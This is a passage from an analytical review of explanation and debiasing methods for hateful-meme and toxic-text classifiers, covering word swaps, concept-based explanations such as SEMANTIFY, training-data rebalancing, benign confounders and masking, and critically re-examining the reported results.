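Even an accurate attribution doesn't show that the model was wrong to use a word. *Demystifying Hateful Content* applies LIME to a classifier that receives a machine-written interpretation along with each meme. For one hateful meme, "white", "dangerous" and "violence" contributed strongly to the prediction, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method works. The same result for a harmless meme would look like bias. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) found that "illegal" had high SHAP values both in texts a classifier correctly flagged as biased (0.35)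 and in texts it wrongly flagged (0.14).

Finally, Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, in *SEMANTIFY*, criticize attribution methods because they can only return words that are in the input. But their tests on Hateful Memes suggest that those words carry information about the classifier. When a second model predicted the classifier's output from a few extracted words, its F1 was 65% with words chosen by Integrated Gradients, 59% with words chosen by a version of SHAP, and 40% with random words. With the whole meme, its F1 was 79%.

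### Swapping one word

A more direct test is to replace only the suspect word. Kumari and colleagues did this with a MAMI meme that a classifier had wrongly labeled misogynous. When they changed "dishwasher" to "pot", the prediction changed too. Nothing else in the meme was different, so the flag must have depended on the choice of word. Replacing the word also keeps the caption grammatical, which deleting it often does not.

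A single swap leaves some doubt about why the score fell. "Pot" may be associated with harmless memes, so adding it could have lowered the score as much as removing "dishwasher" did. Trying "kettle", "toaster" and "fridge" as well would help to rule this out. Putting "dishwasher" into harmless memes about pots would test whether that word is enough to cause a flag.

Hee and colleagues didn't run any swaps, but a few would clarify the goat-meat error:

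- "Goat meat is very popular in Caribbean countries" tests whether the flag depends on "Islamic".
- "Chicken is very popular in Islamic countries" tests whether it depends on "goat".
- The original caption over a different photo tests whether it depends on the picture.

If the classifier also flagged the chicken caption, "Islamic" would be enough to trigger the flag without "goat". If it flagged neither new caption, the combination of the two words would be the likely cause.

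Hateful Memes already contains many such image swaps among its benign confounders. Kiela and colleagues list "dishwasher" among the most frequent words both in hateful memes and in the harmless copies with a new image. A model that flags the word over any picture will therefore misclassify many of those copies. Lippe and colleagues found that their models did quite well on harmless copies with new text but poorly on those with a new image. This suggests many false positives come from the caption, which fits the results of Aggarwal and colleagues' smaller test with memes of famous people.

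### Checking attributions against many swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used word swaps to test attribution methods on a large scale, on text rather than memes. In comments that mention a race, gender or religion, they replaced the group's name with another, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much each swap changed the model's confidence in its original answer. They excluded comments that referred to a group with a slur.

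They then tested whether 16 versions of common attribution methods could predict these changes. A method that works should assign the group's name a high attribution in the comments where swapping the name changes the output most. Occlusion did best on BERT, and some gradient methods did best on Qwen3-4B, a prompted language model.

The gradient methods' performance depended heavily on how each word's scores were combined. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and these methods score each number separately. Averaging the scores worked badly, probably because positive and negative ones cancel out. Using the overall size of the list of scores worked much better. Because this ignores their signs, it can show that "Muslim" mattered but not whether the word raised or lowered the toxicity score. Attention also did better than averaging, so it has some use despite the objections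 to it.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because deleting a group's name is similar to replacing it. The results are still encouraging for finding biased predictions. The best methods also worked on models that developers had already tried to make less biased, and they found bias more reliably than language models' explanations of their own answers did.

However, these swaps can miss bias. If a model reacts equally strongly to "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian", replacing one with another doesn't change its output, even if all three cause false positives. Replacing the name with a word that doesn't refer to a group, as Kumari and colleagues did with "pot", would reveal the bias.

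Wang and colleagues also found that attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Attributions can help an auditor find suspicious predictions from one model, but a company choosing between classifiers still has to compare their error rates on harmless posts.

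## Explaining errors through concepts

A classifier may react to an idea that a meme never states, and attribution methods can't identify that idea. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a racist meme for which Integrated Gradients returned the words "Mexican", "child" and "good". Also, if a classifier flags a harmless meme with "jew" in its caption, SHAP can show that the word raised the score, but not whether the model associates it with a religion, an insult or the Holocaust. Concept methods therefore explain predictions with terms such as "racism" or "genocide", even if the meme doesn't contain them.

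### Keywords from a language model's vocabulary

SEMANTIFY takes its keywords from the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is also the classifier. Its input includes the meme's text, a machine-written caption of the picture, a combination of CLIP's numerical representations of the text and image, and a small network's initial prediction of the label. The prompt ends with "This meme is", and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue it with "offensive" or "normal".

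GPT-2 also assigns a probability to every other word that could come next. SEMANTIFY narrows these words down with four filters:

1. It keeps the most probable words, up to 3,500 of them.
2. It drops words that align too closely with the gradient of the classifier's output, in either direction.
3. It keeps the 20 words that are closest in meaning to the meme according to CLIP.
4. It feeds each of these to GPT-2, along with text that GPT-2 generates from the word, and keeps the word only if the label matches the one the meme received. The four most probable words that pass become the explanation.

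The gradient filter is the hardest to justify. It keeps a word if $|e \cdot \nabla f(m)| \le \varepsilon$, where $e$ and $m$ are the lists of numbers representing the word and the meme, and $f$ is the classifier's output. A product near zero means moving the meme slightly toward the word would hardly change the prediction, so it is odd to use that word as an explanation. The researchers want varied keywords and offer a theorem that such words become relevant after a further step along the gradient. But the theorem assumes $f$ is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), which neural networks generally aren't. In their tests, adding this filter to the other three made little difference.

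The simulatability test measured how well a second model (the simulator) could predict the classifier's output from SEMANTIFY's keywords or from words from attribution methods. The table gives the simulator's F1, which was 79% with the meme alone.

| Source of keywords | Keywords only | Meme and keywords | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 40% | 79% | 0.0 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 59% | 79% | 0.05 |
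| Integrated Gradients | 65% | 79% | 0.002 |
| SEMANTIFY | 85% | 85% | 2.7 |

Only SEMANTIFY's keywords gave the simulator information that it couldn't get from the meme. However, an explanation can help a simulator just by giving away the answer, as the single keyword "offensive" would, without explaining anything. The leakage-adjusted score measures how much the explanation changes the simulator's accuracy, separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that don't, and averages the two results. By this measure, SEMANTIFY's advantage is less than three points out of 100.

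The fourth filter makes leakage almost inevitable. The keywords for a flagged meme are words that the classifier labels offensive, so a simulator can easily learn what they indicate. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients had no such filter, which makes the comparison unfair to them. The filter also can't show that a word influenced the classifier's decision on a particular meme. A classifier might label the word "holocaust" offensive on its own but flag the meme for another reason.

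Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also gave the keywords to the classifier along with the meme. The label stayed the same in 97% of cases, and the probability of that label rose in 86%. They take this as evidence that the keywords influence the model's decisions, but words selected because they produce a label would probably have this effect even if they were irrelevant to the original prediction.

Five people rated the relevance of SEMANTIFY's keywords at 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for Integrated Gradients. Three of the five co-wrote the paper. The raters judged how well the keywords fit the meme, but a keyword can fit well even if the classifier did not use that idea.

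In one of the printed examples, the classifier flagged a harmless joke about Hitler. SEMANTIFY's keywords included "jew", "holocaust" and "hitler", and the researchers attribute the error to Hitler's face in the picture. But Integrated Gradients returned "adolf" for the same meme, so his name was in the text that GPT-2 received, and the name alone may have been enough to cause the error. Changing only the picture or only the name could distinguish between these explanations, which keywords about the meme's theme can't do.

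### Switching off one concept

*Seeing Through VisualBERT* (Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal, 2024) built concepts into the classifier itself to test how removing one changes the prediction.

They first needed a list of concepts. Three postgraduate students went through memes from the Hateful Memes dataset and added a concept whenever the existing ones didn't fit. Each student produced a list, and the researchers chose the one that was most similar to the memes according to CLIP. It has 18 concepts, shown here with the number of memes that received each:

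| Concept | Memes | Concept | Memes | Concept | Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 3,000 | racism | 405 | white supremacy | 205 |
| indecency | 831 | misogynistic | 381 | gore | 178 |
| holocaust | 535 | violence | 360 | adult | 172 |
| nazism | 510 | anti-muslim | 345 | immoral | 151 |
| extremism | 431 | genocide | 292 | politics | 122 |
| immigration | 430 | terrorism | 276 | international-relation | 88 |

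The model represents each concept as a list of 768 numbers, $c_i$, and adds these lists together with different weights:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{18} \left(w_i^{s} + w_i^{d}\right) c_i$$

The weight $w_i^{s}$ is the same for every meme, while $w_i^{d}$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the concept's numbers match those of the words in the meme. The image affects neither weight. VisualBERT takes $L$ as input along with the text and the image regions.

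VisualBERT could classify a meme without using $L$, since the text and picture usually contain enough information. To prevent this, the researchers added two side classifiers, one that receives only VisualBERT's summary of the meme and one that receives only $L$. They trained the rest of the model to make both fail, so that predicting the label would require the meme and the concepts together.

To measure a concept's effect on one prediction, they set its weight to zero and run the model again:

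$$\text{effect}_i = \left|\, p(t, v, L^{-i}) - p(t, v, L) \,\right|$$

Here $t$ is the text, $v$ is the image, $L^{-i}$ is the sum without concept $i$, and $p$ is the predicted probability. If a meme scores 0.80 with the concept "anti-muslim" and 0.65 without it (invented figures), that concept has an effect of 0.15.

Removing a concept and measuring how much the prediction changes will understate the concept's importance if it overlaps with another. "Holocaust" and "nazism" have a lot in common, so if the researchers remove "holocaust", the model can recover much of the idea from "nazism", and the prediction will hardly change.

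They call their remedy de-confounding. They train a network, $W$, to reconstruct each concept from the sum of the others. They then calculate a projection $P$ that removes everything $W$ can use, so that $WP = 0$, and replace each $c_i$ with $Pc_i$. $W$ can then no longer recover "holocaust" from the other concepts, but a newly trained network might still find traces of it. The word may also remain in the meme's text, and the researchers rely partly on the side classifiers to deal with that.

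### "Mohammed", blackness and "jew"

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used the concept effects to explain six errors. The classifier flagged the three harmless memes in the table and missed the three offensive ones.

| Meme | Correct label | Concepts with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "Mohammed" | Harmless | anti-muslim, terrorism, genocide, violence, adult |
| Refers to blackness | Harmless | violence, racism, genocide, anti-muslim, holocaust |
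| Contains the word "jew" | Harmless | violence, genocide, terrorism, extremism, nazism |
| Wordplay about SpongeBob | Offensive | indecency, holocaust, funny, immigration, racism |
| Offensive text on an unrelated humorous picture | Offensive | holocaust, violence, gore, nazism, funny |
| Sexual remark on a violent picture | Offensive | misogynistic, gore, holocaust, extremism, nazism |

The researchers conclude that "Mohammed" was enough to get the first meme flagged, and that the idea of blackness was enough for the second, though it had nothing to do with racism. They attribute both errors to dataset bias. For the third, they suggest that the picture gave too little context and that the model had learned to associate "jew" with antisemitic memes, an association that would also be dataset bias.

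They trace the bias to the many racist memes (about 47%) and religious memes (about 39%) in the dataset. These percentages match Kiela and colleagues' breakdown of the groups attacked in the development set, where they appear to be shares of the hateful memes, not of all memes. If the 36% of training memes that are hateful have the same mix, about 17% of all training memes attack people for their race or ethnicity and 14% for their religion.

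These shares don't show how often harmless memes use the same words. Kumari and colleagues' word counts are better evidence of dataset bias. They suggest that about 65% of the training memes with "muslims" are hateful.

The concepts listed for the harmless memes may not explain why the classifier flagged them, because the lists for the offensive memes it missed look much the same. One meme that the model classified as harmless had the concepts "Holocaust", "violence", "gore" and "nazism", which would have been a convincing explanation if the meme had been flagged.

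The formula takes the absolute value of the change in score, so a concept that lowered the score ranks as high as one that raised it. "Anti-muslim" may even have lowered the model's offensiveness score for the "Mohammed" meme. Reporting the direction of each change would show whether it did. The researchers also didn't replace "Mohammed" with another name, which would have tested their explanation directly.

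### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

For a broader test, annotators marked which of the 18 concepts were relevant to each offensive meme in the test set. On average, the five concepts with the largest effects included 26% of the relevant ones, while five chosen at random would include about 28% (5/18). Attribution methods applied to the same model did only slightly better than the 26%, at 27% to 31%.

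Without de-confounding, the figure for concept effects rises to 30%, but a few concepts dominate the list regardless of the meme. De-confounding leaves the average effects of all the concepts nearly equal, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues defend it as correct in principle despite the lower score. Recall at chance level could mean that the classifier relies on irrelevant concepts, as they believe it did when it correctly flagged one antisemitic meme, or that the rankings are mostly noise. The test included no harmless memes, so the only evidence on false positives is the three examples.

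The training method makes such a result unsurprising. The researchers report that the model receives the numbers for each concept's name but not the annotators' record of which memes belong to that concept. Training adjusts the weights only to predict whether a meme is offensive. Nothing requires "genocide" to have a high weight for memes about genocide, so the name may be a poor guide to what the model uses that input for.

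Training on the annotations would create a different problem. The annotators could see the labels and were told to mark harmless memes as "funny", so "funny" is nearly a synonym for "harmless". They didn't apply it to every harmless meme, since the training set has about 5,000 of those. The researchers note that "funny" was among the top concepts for two offensive memes the model missed. If the concept mostly stands for the label, this adds nothing to the fact that the model classified those memes as harmless.

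Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured these effects only in a model they had rebuilt to depend on 18 concepts. An ordinary VisualBERT classifier, like the one that flagged the goat-meat meme, has no concept inputs to switch off. It might flag the "Mohammed" meme too, but these experiments can't show why. They describe the framework as a proof of concept, tested on one model and one dataset.

### Attribution compared with measured effects

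The rebuilt model does allow a useful comparison between the concepts' effects and the results of several attribution methods. For each meme, the researchers ranked the 18 concepts by effect and by each method. The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation between the effect ranking and each method's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column gives the F1 of a simulator that saw only the ranked concepts.

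| Ranking method | Correlation with effects | Simulator's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.916 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | −0.002 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | −0.005 | 0.68 |
| Measured effects | 1 | 0.46 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that attribution methods don't guarantee causality and that simple methods come closer to it than complex ones. Only the saliency results support the claim about simple methods. Input × gradient, which they also class as simple, produced a ranking unrelated to the effects.

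Much of this pattern may arise because some scores include the direction of a change and others only its size. The effects have no sign, and neither do saliency scores by default in the software they used, but the other methods produce positive and negative scores. A concept that greatly lowers the probability would rank first by effect but last by signed attribution, so the correlation could be near zero even if a method measured the size of every effect correctly.

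The starting point of the calculation matters too. In an appendix, the researchers show that Integrated Gradients gives essentially the same values as their effects when calculated for one concept at a time, starting from zeros. Their experiments instead treated all the concepts as one input, alongside the text and the image, and used random starting points. The low correlation is therefore more a warning about that set-up than proof that the method can't measure causes.

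The simulator's F1 was only 0.46 when the concepts were ranked by their measured effects, compared with 0.68 when they were ranked by DeepLIFT SHAP, whose ranking had no relationship to those effects. An explanation can therefore predict a classifier's answers well without identifying what would change them. This weakens the main evidence for SEMANTIFY, which comes from the same kind of test.

### Testing a classifier without rebuilding it

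Researchers can also look for a concept inside an existing classifier. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) did this with three text classifiers, named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data. They tested whether describing a protected group with a negative emotion word was enough for a classifier to label a sentence abusive. People who describe discrimination or object to hate often write such sentences.

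They filled the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with groups such as Muslims and immigrants and with 368 words for disgust or anger. They then trained a simple linear classifier to separate the model's internal numbers for these sentences from those for random tweets. The direction that separates the two, $v$, represents the concept. For any text $x$, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

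$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's list of numbers for the text and $h$ turns that list into an abuse score. A positive value means that moving the text slightly toward the concept would raise the score.

Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated this for 2,000 ordinary tweets. For the TweetEval classifier, the value was always positive and averaged 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For the Jigsaw classifier, it was also always positive, but the average of 0.04 was no higher than for random concepts. Both classifiers had learned to associate the concept with abuse, but only the TweetEval classifier's association was strong enough that it would probably override the context.

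A separate test supports this. It used HateCheck sentences, half of which attacked a group and half of which objected to such attacks in similar language, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Averaged over all thresholds, TweetEval's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, while Civil Comments and Jigsaw reached 59% and 60%. On other sentences about groups such as Canadians and teachers, Jigsaw averaged 72% to 92%, depending on the emotion. The two sets of sentences differ in more than the groups, so the protected groups' names may account for only part of this gap.

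The agreement between the tests is encouraging but limited, because there were only three classifiers and two were almost tied. The method also assumes that a single direction can represent the concept, and the researchers recommend it only for comparing models. Still, someone could use it to test an existing meme classifier for concepts such as "photo of a mosque" or "woman in a kitchen" without retraining it.

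Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, also leave the classifier unchanged, but they explain its predictions in sentences, which GPT-2 writes from the classifier's internal representation of a meme. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to reproduce the original prediction from GPT-2's output. During training, the researchers replace a random fifth of the internal values for one example with those from another, in both the original layers and the copy, and train the copy to respond as the original does.

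For VisualBERT on Hateful Memes, the explainer's labels matched the classifier's with an F1 of 99.4%. In a harder test, the researchers altered the classifier's internal representation so that its label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed too. The explainer scored 51.5% on a measure combining how often it gave a usable answer and how well those answers matched the classifier's, compared with about 40% for simpler versions of the training. For another classifier, FLAVA, the full method did worse than a simpler version, scoring 25% compared with 45%.

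Both scores measure only whether the labels match, so an explanation can give the wrong reason and still count as faithful. VisualBERT correctly flagged an antisemitic meme, but CAuSE's explanation was that it "promotes negative stereotypes about people who are Muslim". The mistake could have come from VisualBERT or GPT-2. Another classifier flagged a harmless meme, and the explanation was that it "promotes harmful stereotypes", which doesn't help identify the word or picture responsible.

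Other researchers build classifiers that work from written ideas from the start. The machine-written interpretations in *Demystifying Hateful Content* let LIME point to words that the meme doesn't contain, but one of the printed interpretations is so inaccurate that it changes the hateful message. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a text classifier for hate speech and counterspeech in which a language model first rates each text on a set of readable concepts. The prediction depends on those ratings, so it is clear which concepts the classifier used. The classifier could still flag a harmless post about halal food if the language model rated the post high for extremism, so the bias may just move to the rating step.

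Any fixed list of concepts also limits which errors one can find. For example, the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested often flagged harmless jokes that named a group and used unusual capitalization. The trigger could be the group's name, the capitalization, the joke format or some combination. A list of themes like "genocide" and "racism" has no entry for capitalization, joke formats or site names like "demotivational".

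## Correcting the training data

If a classifier flags harmless comments containing "gay" because its training data contains too few of them, the obvious remedy is to add more. Such comments are rare, which caused the bias, so collecting and labeling more would be expensive. Dixon and colleagues instead used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were all non-toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were.

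For each term that appeared too often in toxic comments, the researchers added enough non-toxic passages to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset, 9.6%. About 370 of the 640 comments with "gay" were toxic. Reducing that share to 9.6% takes a total of about 3,850 comments, so "gay" needed roughly 3,200 new passages. The same calculation for all the terms whose frequencies they published gives about 4,900 new passages, close to the 4,620 they added. Roughly two thirds of the new passages were therefore probably added to correct for "gay".

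They also balanced each term within separate ranges of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the new passages had been long, a model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and still flagged "I am a gay man".

To check that the extra text alone didn't explain any improvement, Dixon and colleagues trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from articles.

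| | Original data | Random passages added | Balanced passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of gaps between terms in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of gaps between terms in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The random passages made every figure slightly worse, so the improvement came from the terms in the balanced passages. Adding only harmless text might have caused the model to miss more abuse of the groups named, but the false negative rates became more equal too. (All of them could still have risen together.)

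Most of the inequality in false positives remained. If the sums cover all ten training runs of each model, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. One likely reason is that encyclopedia articles use these words differently from people in a discussion. An article about the gay rights movement has few examples of people saying "I am gay".

The balancing rule can also miss a word that scores too high without appearing in many toxic comments. Only about 3% of the comments with "bisexual" were toxic, so the rule would add no passages for it. Yet Borkan and colleagues found that an early version of Perspective scored harmless sentences with "bisexual" too high. The model probably represents the word with numbers similar to those for "gay", so some of the weight it learned for "gay" carries over to "bisexual".

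The method also depends on a list of terms, which Dixon and colleagues wrote by hand. They note that words with many uses, such as "white" and "black", are harder to correct. A passage about a black cat counts as a harmless example of "black" but does not help the model classify comments about Black people.

Wikipedia articles contain plenty of harmless text with words like "Muslim" or "rape", but there is no comparable supply of harmless memes with these words, so people who want to balance a meme dataset have to make their own.

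### Benign confounders

Kiela and colleagues did this by hand for Hateful Memes. They worried that words like "black" or "white" might happen to correlate with hate and that a model would learn the correlation. When annotators rated a meme hateful, they looked for the smallest change to the image or the text that would make it harmless. For the skunk meme, that could mean a photo of roses or the new text "skunks have a very particular smell". Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme, or about 4,500 hours for 10,000 memes.

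Copying a caption onto a harmless picture gives every word in the caption a harmless example, including words nobody suspected of causing bias. Unlike Dixon's passages, this method doesn't require a list of suspect words.

In the development and test sets, 20% of the memes are harmless copies with a new image and 20% are harmless copies with new text. Together, these copies make up four fifths of the harmless memes.

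The training set is less well balanced than the development and original test sets. Lippe and colleagues count 3,050 hateful memes in it, of which 1,750 are hateful because of the text or image alone. Only the other 1,300, or 43%, depend on the combination of text and image and so have harmless copies of both kinds. That share is 80% in the other two sets.

This leaves a correlation for the model to learn. Suppose 100 hateful training memes contain a certain word, 43 of them have a harmless copy with the same caption, and no other meme uses the word. The word then appears in 143 memes, 70% of which are hateful. Kumari and colleagues' word counts give a similar figure for "muslims", roughly 65%.

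Even pairing every hateful meme that contains a given word with a harmless copy would not fully remove the correlation. Half of the memes with that word would then be hateful, compared with 36% of the training set overall. Lowering the word's hateful share to 36% would take about 1.8 harmless memes for each hateful one. Dixon's method targets the dataset's overall share directly, while one-to-one pairing matches that share only if half the dataset is hateful.

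### Zhong's rules

The copies also introduced a new pattern, which Zhong used to predict labels in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020). Zhong grouped memes that shared a picture or a caption, using a method that recognizes a picture even with different text on it. About 31% of the memes in the training and development sets had a repeated picture, and 38% had a repeated caption.

Many of the memes formed groups of three, in which the first shared its picture with the second and its caption with the third, while the second and third shared neither. The procedure for making benign confounders produces such groups, with the first meme as the hateful original and the other two as its harmless copies. Zhong therefore labeled the first meme hateful and the other two harmless, without considering the content of their captions or pictures. This rule was about 98% accurate on the groups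 of three in the development set.

A second rule covered pairs of memes that shared only a picture or only a caption. Most pairs had one hateful and one harmless, so Zhong labeled the meme with the higher model score as hateful and the other as harmless.

Groups of three made up about 40% of the development and test memes, and pairs about 10%. Zhong used the first rule to label the groups in the test sets, added those memes to the training data, and applied the second rule to the models' predictions. This method reached 86.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.923. Trained annotators had matched 84.7% of the labels on the original test set, so the method appeared to do better than people.

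Zhong calls it the winning solution of Facebook's competition on the dataset, but Zhong is not among the five winning teams Meta AI lists. DrivenData's results page, *Hateful Memes*, shows that the top five had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.84 and accuracies between 70% and 75%.

Zhong also suggests that learning from the rule-labeled memes made the models better at classifying memes outside the groups. The reported gain of just over ten points could have occurred without this improvement. If a model was right about 65% of the memes in the groups of three and the rule raised this to 98%, overall accuracy would rise by 13 points even if accuracy on the other memes stayed the same.

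Zhong acknowledges that the rules may have little practical use. A meme on a real platform doesn't come with two altered copies, and a classifier that scores one meme at a time couldn't compare them anyway. The pattern is mainly a problem for the benchmark, because a system that processes the whole test set at once can score well without understanding the memes.

A related imbalance can affect ordinary classifiers. The original picture and caption each appear in both a hateful and a harmless meme, but the replacements appear only in harmless ones. If annotators often chose flowers or smiling people as replacement pictures, a model could learn to treat memes containing them as harmless. It would then miss hateful memes rather than flag harmless ones.

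### Showing the copies more often

Lippe and colleagues, who came fourth in the competition, tried to make better use of the copies already in the training set. Their models did poorly on hateful and harmless memes with the same caption, so the team showed the models these memes three times as often. They call them "text confounders" because the two memes share the same text, though their images differ.

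They describe this as effective, but their published scores don't support that. On the development set, an ensemble (several models whose predictions they combined) had an AUC of 0.798 without the extra repetitions and 0.796 with them. The AUC reached 0.800 only when they also gave hateful memes more weight in training. The ensemble with both changes scored 0.786 on the first test set, compared with 0.747 for a single model with neither. But that difference also includes the benefit of using several models, and they report no test score for the ensemble without either change.

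After these changes, the model still relied too much on the caption. Lippe and colleagues also tried training it to score each hateful meme above its harmless copy, which lowered the test AUC from 0.791 to 0.781.

Repeating memes may have helped so little because it adds no new contexts. A large network can memorize that a caption is hateful over one photo and harmless over another, but that doesn't help it classify the same caption over a third. Some captions also require knowledge the model lacks. Lippe and colleagues found that it didn't recognize Anne Frank or the Ku Klux Klan, and it wouldn't learn who they are from seeing the same memes three times as often.

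Collecting more varied examples would address the first problem. Sharma and Patil released MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes from six existing datasets, including 3,289 for classifying hate. Its annotations record whether the detail that decides the label is in the text, the image or both, and give a reason. The classifiers in their experiments receive only the memes, so the annotations don't correct a shortcut by themselves. The annotations could help an auditor check whether a model responds to the decisive detail or to a group's name, but Sharma and Patil don't report false positives.

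### Machine-made neutral memes

*Labels or Input?* replaces the annotators with language and image models, which produced 2,479 harmless variants of hateful memes in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the picture, ignoring the text on it.
2. A language model judges the caption and the description separately. The meme goes forward only if the caption is hateful and the picture is not.
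3. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the caption to be neutral or positive. If the original names a group, the new caption has to keep the name.
4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash creates a new meme from the description and the new caption.

The third step makes the method relevant to false positives, because a rewritten caption without "Muslims" would not weaken the link between that word and hate. The new picture should also resemble the old one, which gives the model a harmless example of similar visual content.

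Nine of the study's ten models had a higher weighted F1 when trained with the new memes than without them, by between 0.3 and 5.4 points. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes according to their size. It fell slightly for the tenth model, an image model called DeiT. Accuracy changed by no more than two points and fell for all three text-only models. Many of these changes are within the published margins of error.

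The paper attributes the higher F1 to less reliance on superficial features, but the models may simply have flagged more memes. The study doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from accuracy, F1 and the share of hateful memes in the test set. The test set has about 3,000 memes, the same number as the competition's two test sets combined. By Lippe and colleagues' counts, about 41% of the memes in those two sets are hateful. The last column below uses that figure.

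| Model and training data | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text only), original | 58.9% | 47.2% | 4% |
| RoBERTa, with neutral memes | 57.1% | 52.5% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL (text and image), original | 70.8% | 69.6% | 15% |
| Qwen2-VL, with neutral memes | 71.9% | 71.3% | 18% |

(The scores with neutral memes also fit models that catch nearly all hate and flag half or more of the harmless memes. That is less plausible and would make the increases larger.)

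RoBERTa originally labeled almost every meme harmless, so its accuracy was about the same as the share of harmless memes in the test set, and its F1 was low. Training with the neutral memes made it find more hateful memes but also flag more harmless ones. Qwen2-VL had the best scores, but its increase was small and could be noise. Either model might have become less likely to flag harmless memes that name a group and more likely to flag other harmless memes, but the study gives no results for particular words or groups.

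It is also unclear how much the neutral memes contributed to these changes. The study balanced both training sets by randomly removing memes from the larger class. Including validation data, the original set has about 11,950 memes and the extended one about 13,830. If each is half hateful, the extended set has about 940 more hateful memes. None of the generated memes are hateful, so these must be original memes that the smaller set left out. Unlike Dixon's experiment, this one had no control for the effect of extra data.

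Reviewers compared 200 of the new memes with their originals and gave most of them good ratings. Seven had no caption, and others had misspellings or a caption that didn't fit the picture. One new meme left out the person with a disability shown in the original, so it can't teach the model that pictures of disabled people are harmless.

The generated memes could also create new shortcuts. Gemini drew all of them and all are harmless, so a model can lower its training error by learning that Gemini's style predicts a harmless meme, much as it can learn that the site name "demotivational" predicts misogyny. It could also learn that captions in GPT-4o-mini's friendly tone are safe. Neither shortcut would help it classify a real photo captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries".

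Running more hateful memes through the same programs would break this link, but the researchers chose not to generate hateful content. Putting the new captions on the original photos would at least remove the difference in visual style. Testing the models on real, harmless memes that name a group would show whether they had learned not to flag a meme just for naming one.

### Masking and resampling on MAMI

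Researchers can also change or remove memes already in the dataset instead of adding new ones. Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini (2023) proposed hiding suspect elements in the MAMI training memes, and their 2025 paper compares this with other corrections. They used the score $S(e)$, which measures how strongly a word or image tag is associated with one class, to choose the elements.

Masking replaces words biased toward the misogynous label with a placeholder in the misogynous memes. For example, "When you can't afford a new dishwasher" becomes "When you can't afford a new" followed by the placeholder. Words biased toward the non-misogynous label, such as "ambulance", get a different placeholder in the non-misogynous memes. For pictures, the classifier receives a list of objects with the probability that each is present. Masking sets a suspect object's probability to zero and adds a marker that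 something is missing.

Balducci and colleagues applied this to an ensemble of five simple classifiers. They compared it with REPAIR, a resampling method that weights each training example based on its share of the model's error. Their version of REPAIR keeps only the half of each class with the largest weights, in order to remove the memes that a shortcut classifies easily. The table gives AUCs for MAMI's ordinary test set and for the hard set of memes chosen for their suspect words and objects.

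| Input | Correction | Ordinary test | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | None | 0.779 | 0.799 |
| | Masking | 0.765 | 0.819 |
| | REPAIR | 0.725 | 0.679 |
| Text only | None | 0.731 | 0.761 |
| | Masking | 0.731 | 0.792 |
| | REPAIR | 0.668 | 0.692 |
| Image only | None | 0.688 | 0.609 |
| | Masking | 0.663 | 0.622 |
| | REPAIR | 0.663 | 0.581 |

Masking improved the results on the hard set for every type of input. It worked best for text, where it barely lowered the results on ordinary memes. For images, the loss on ordinary memes was larger than the gain on hard ones. With text and images together, the gain of 0.020 on hard memes was nearly offset by the loss of 0.015 on ordinary ones, so the combined bias measure, MBE, only rose from 0.789 to 0.792.

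The gains may also be partly due to chance. If the hard set is about as large as the one Rizzi and colleagues built, with 70 memes in each class, a single AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Comparing two models on the same memes is more precise than that, but the paper doesn't test whether the differences are significant.

REPAIR did worse than no correction in all six comparisons. It left the classifiers with half as many training memes, which could explain much of the drop. Training on a random half of the memes would have shown how much. REPAIR may also have kept many memes with wrong or disputed labels, because these are among the memes with a large error.

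### What happens to an unlabeled meme?

A more basic problem with masking by class is that the placeholder itself reveals the class. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 training memes contain "dishwasher" and 90 of them are misogynous. Masking puts the placeholder in those 90 memes only, so it predicts misogyny better than the word did. The word remains only in the ten harmless memes. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat the placeholder as a sign of misogyny and "dishwasher" as a sign of its absence.

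The masking rule depends on the label, which nobody knows when a new meme arrives. There are three ways to handle this, and each has a flaw:

- Leave new memes as they are. "Dishwasher" then lowers the score, which protects harmless jokes about dishwashers but hides misogynous ones.
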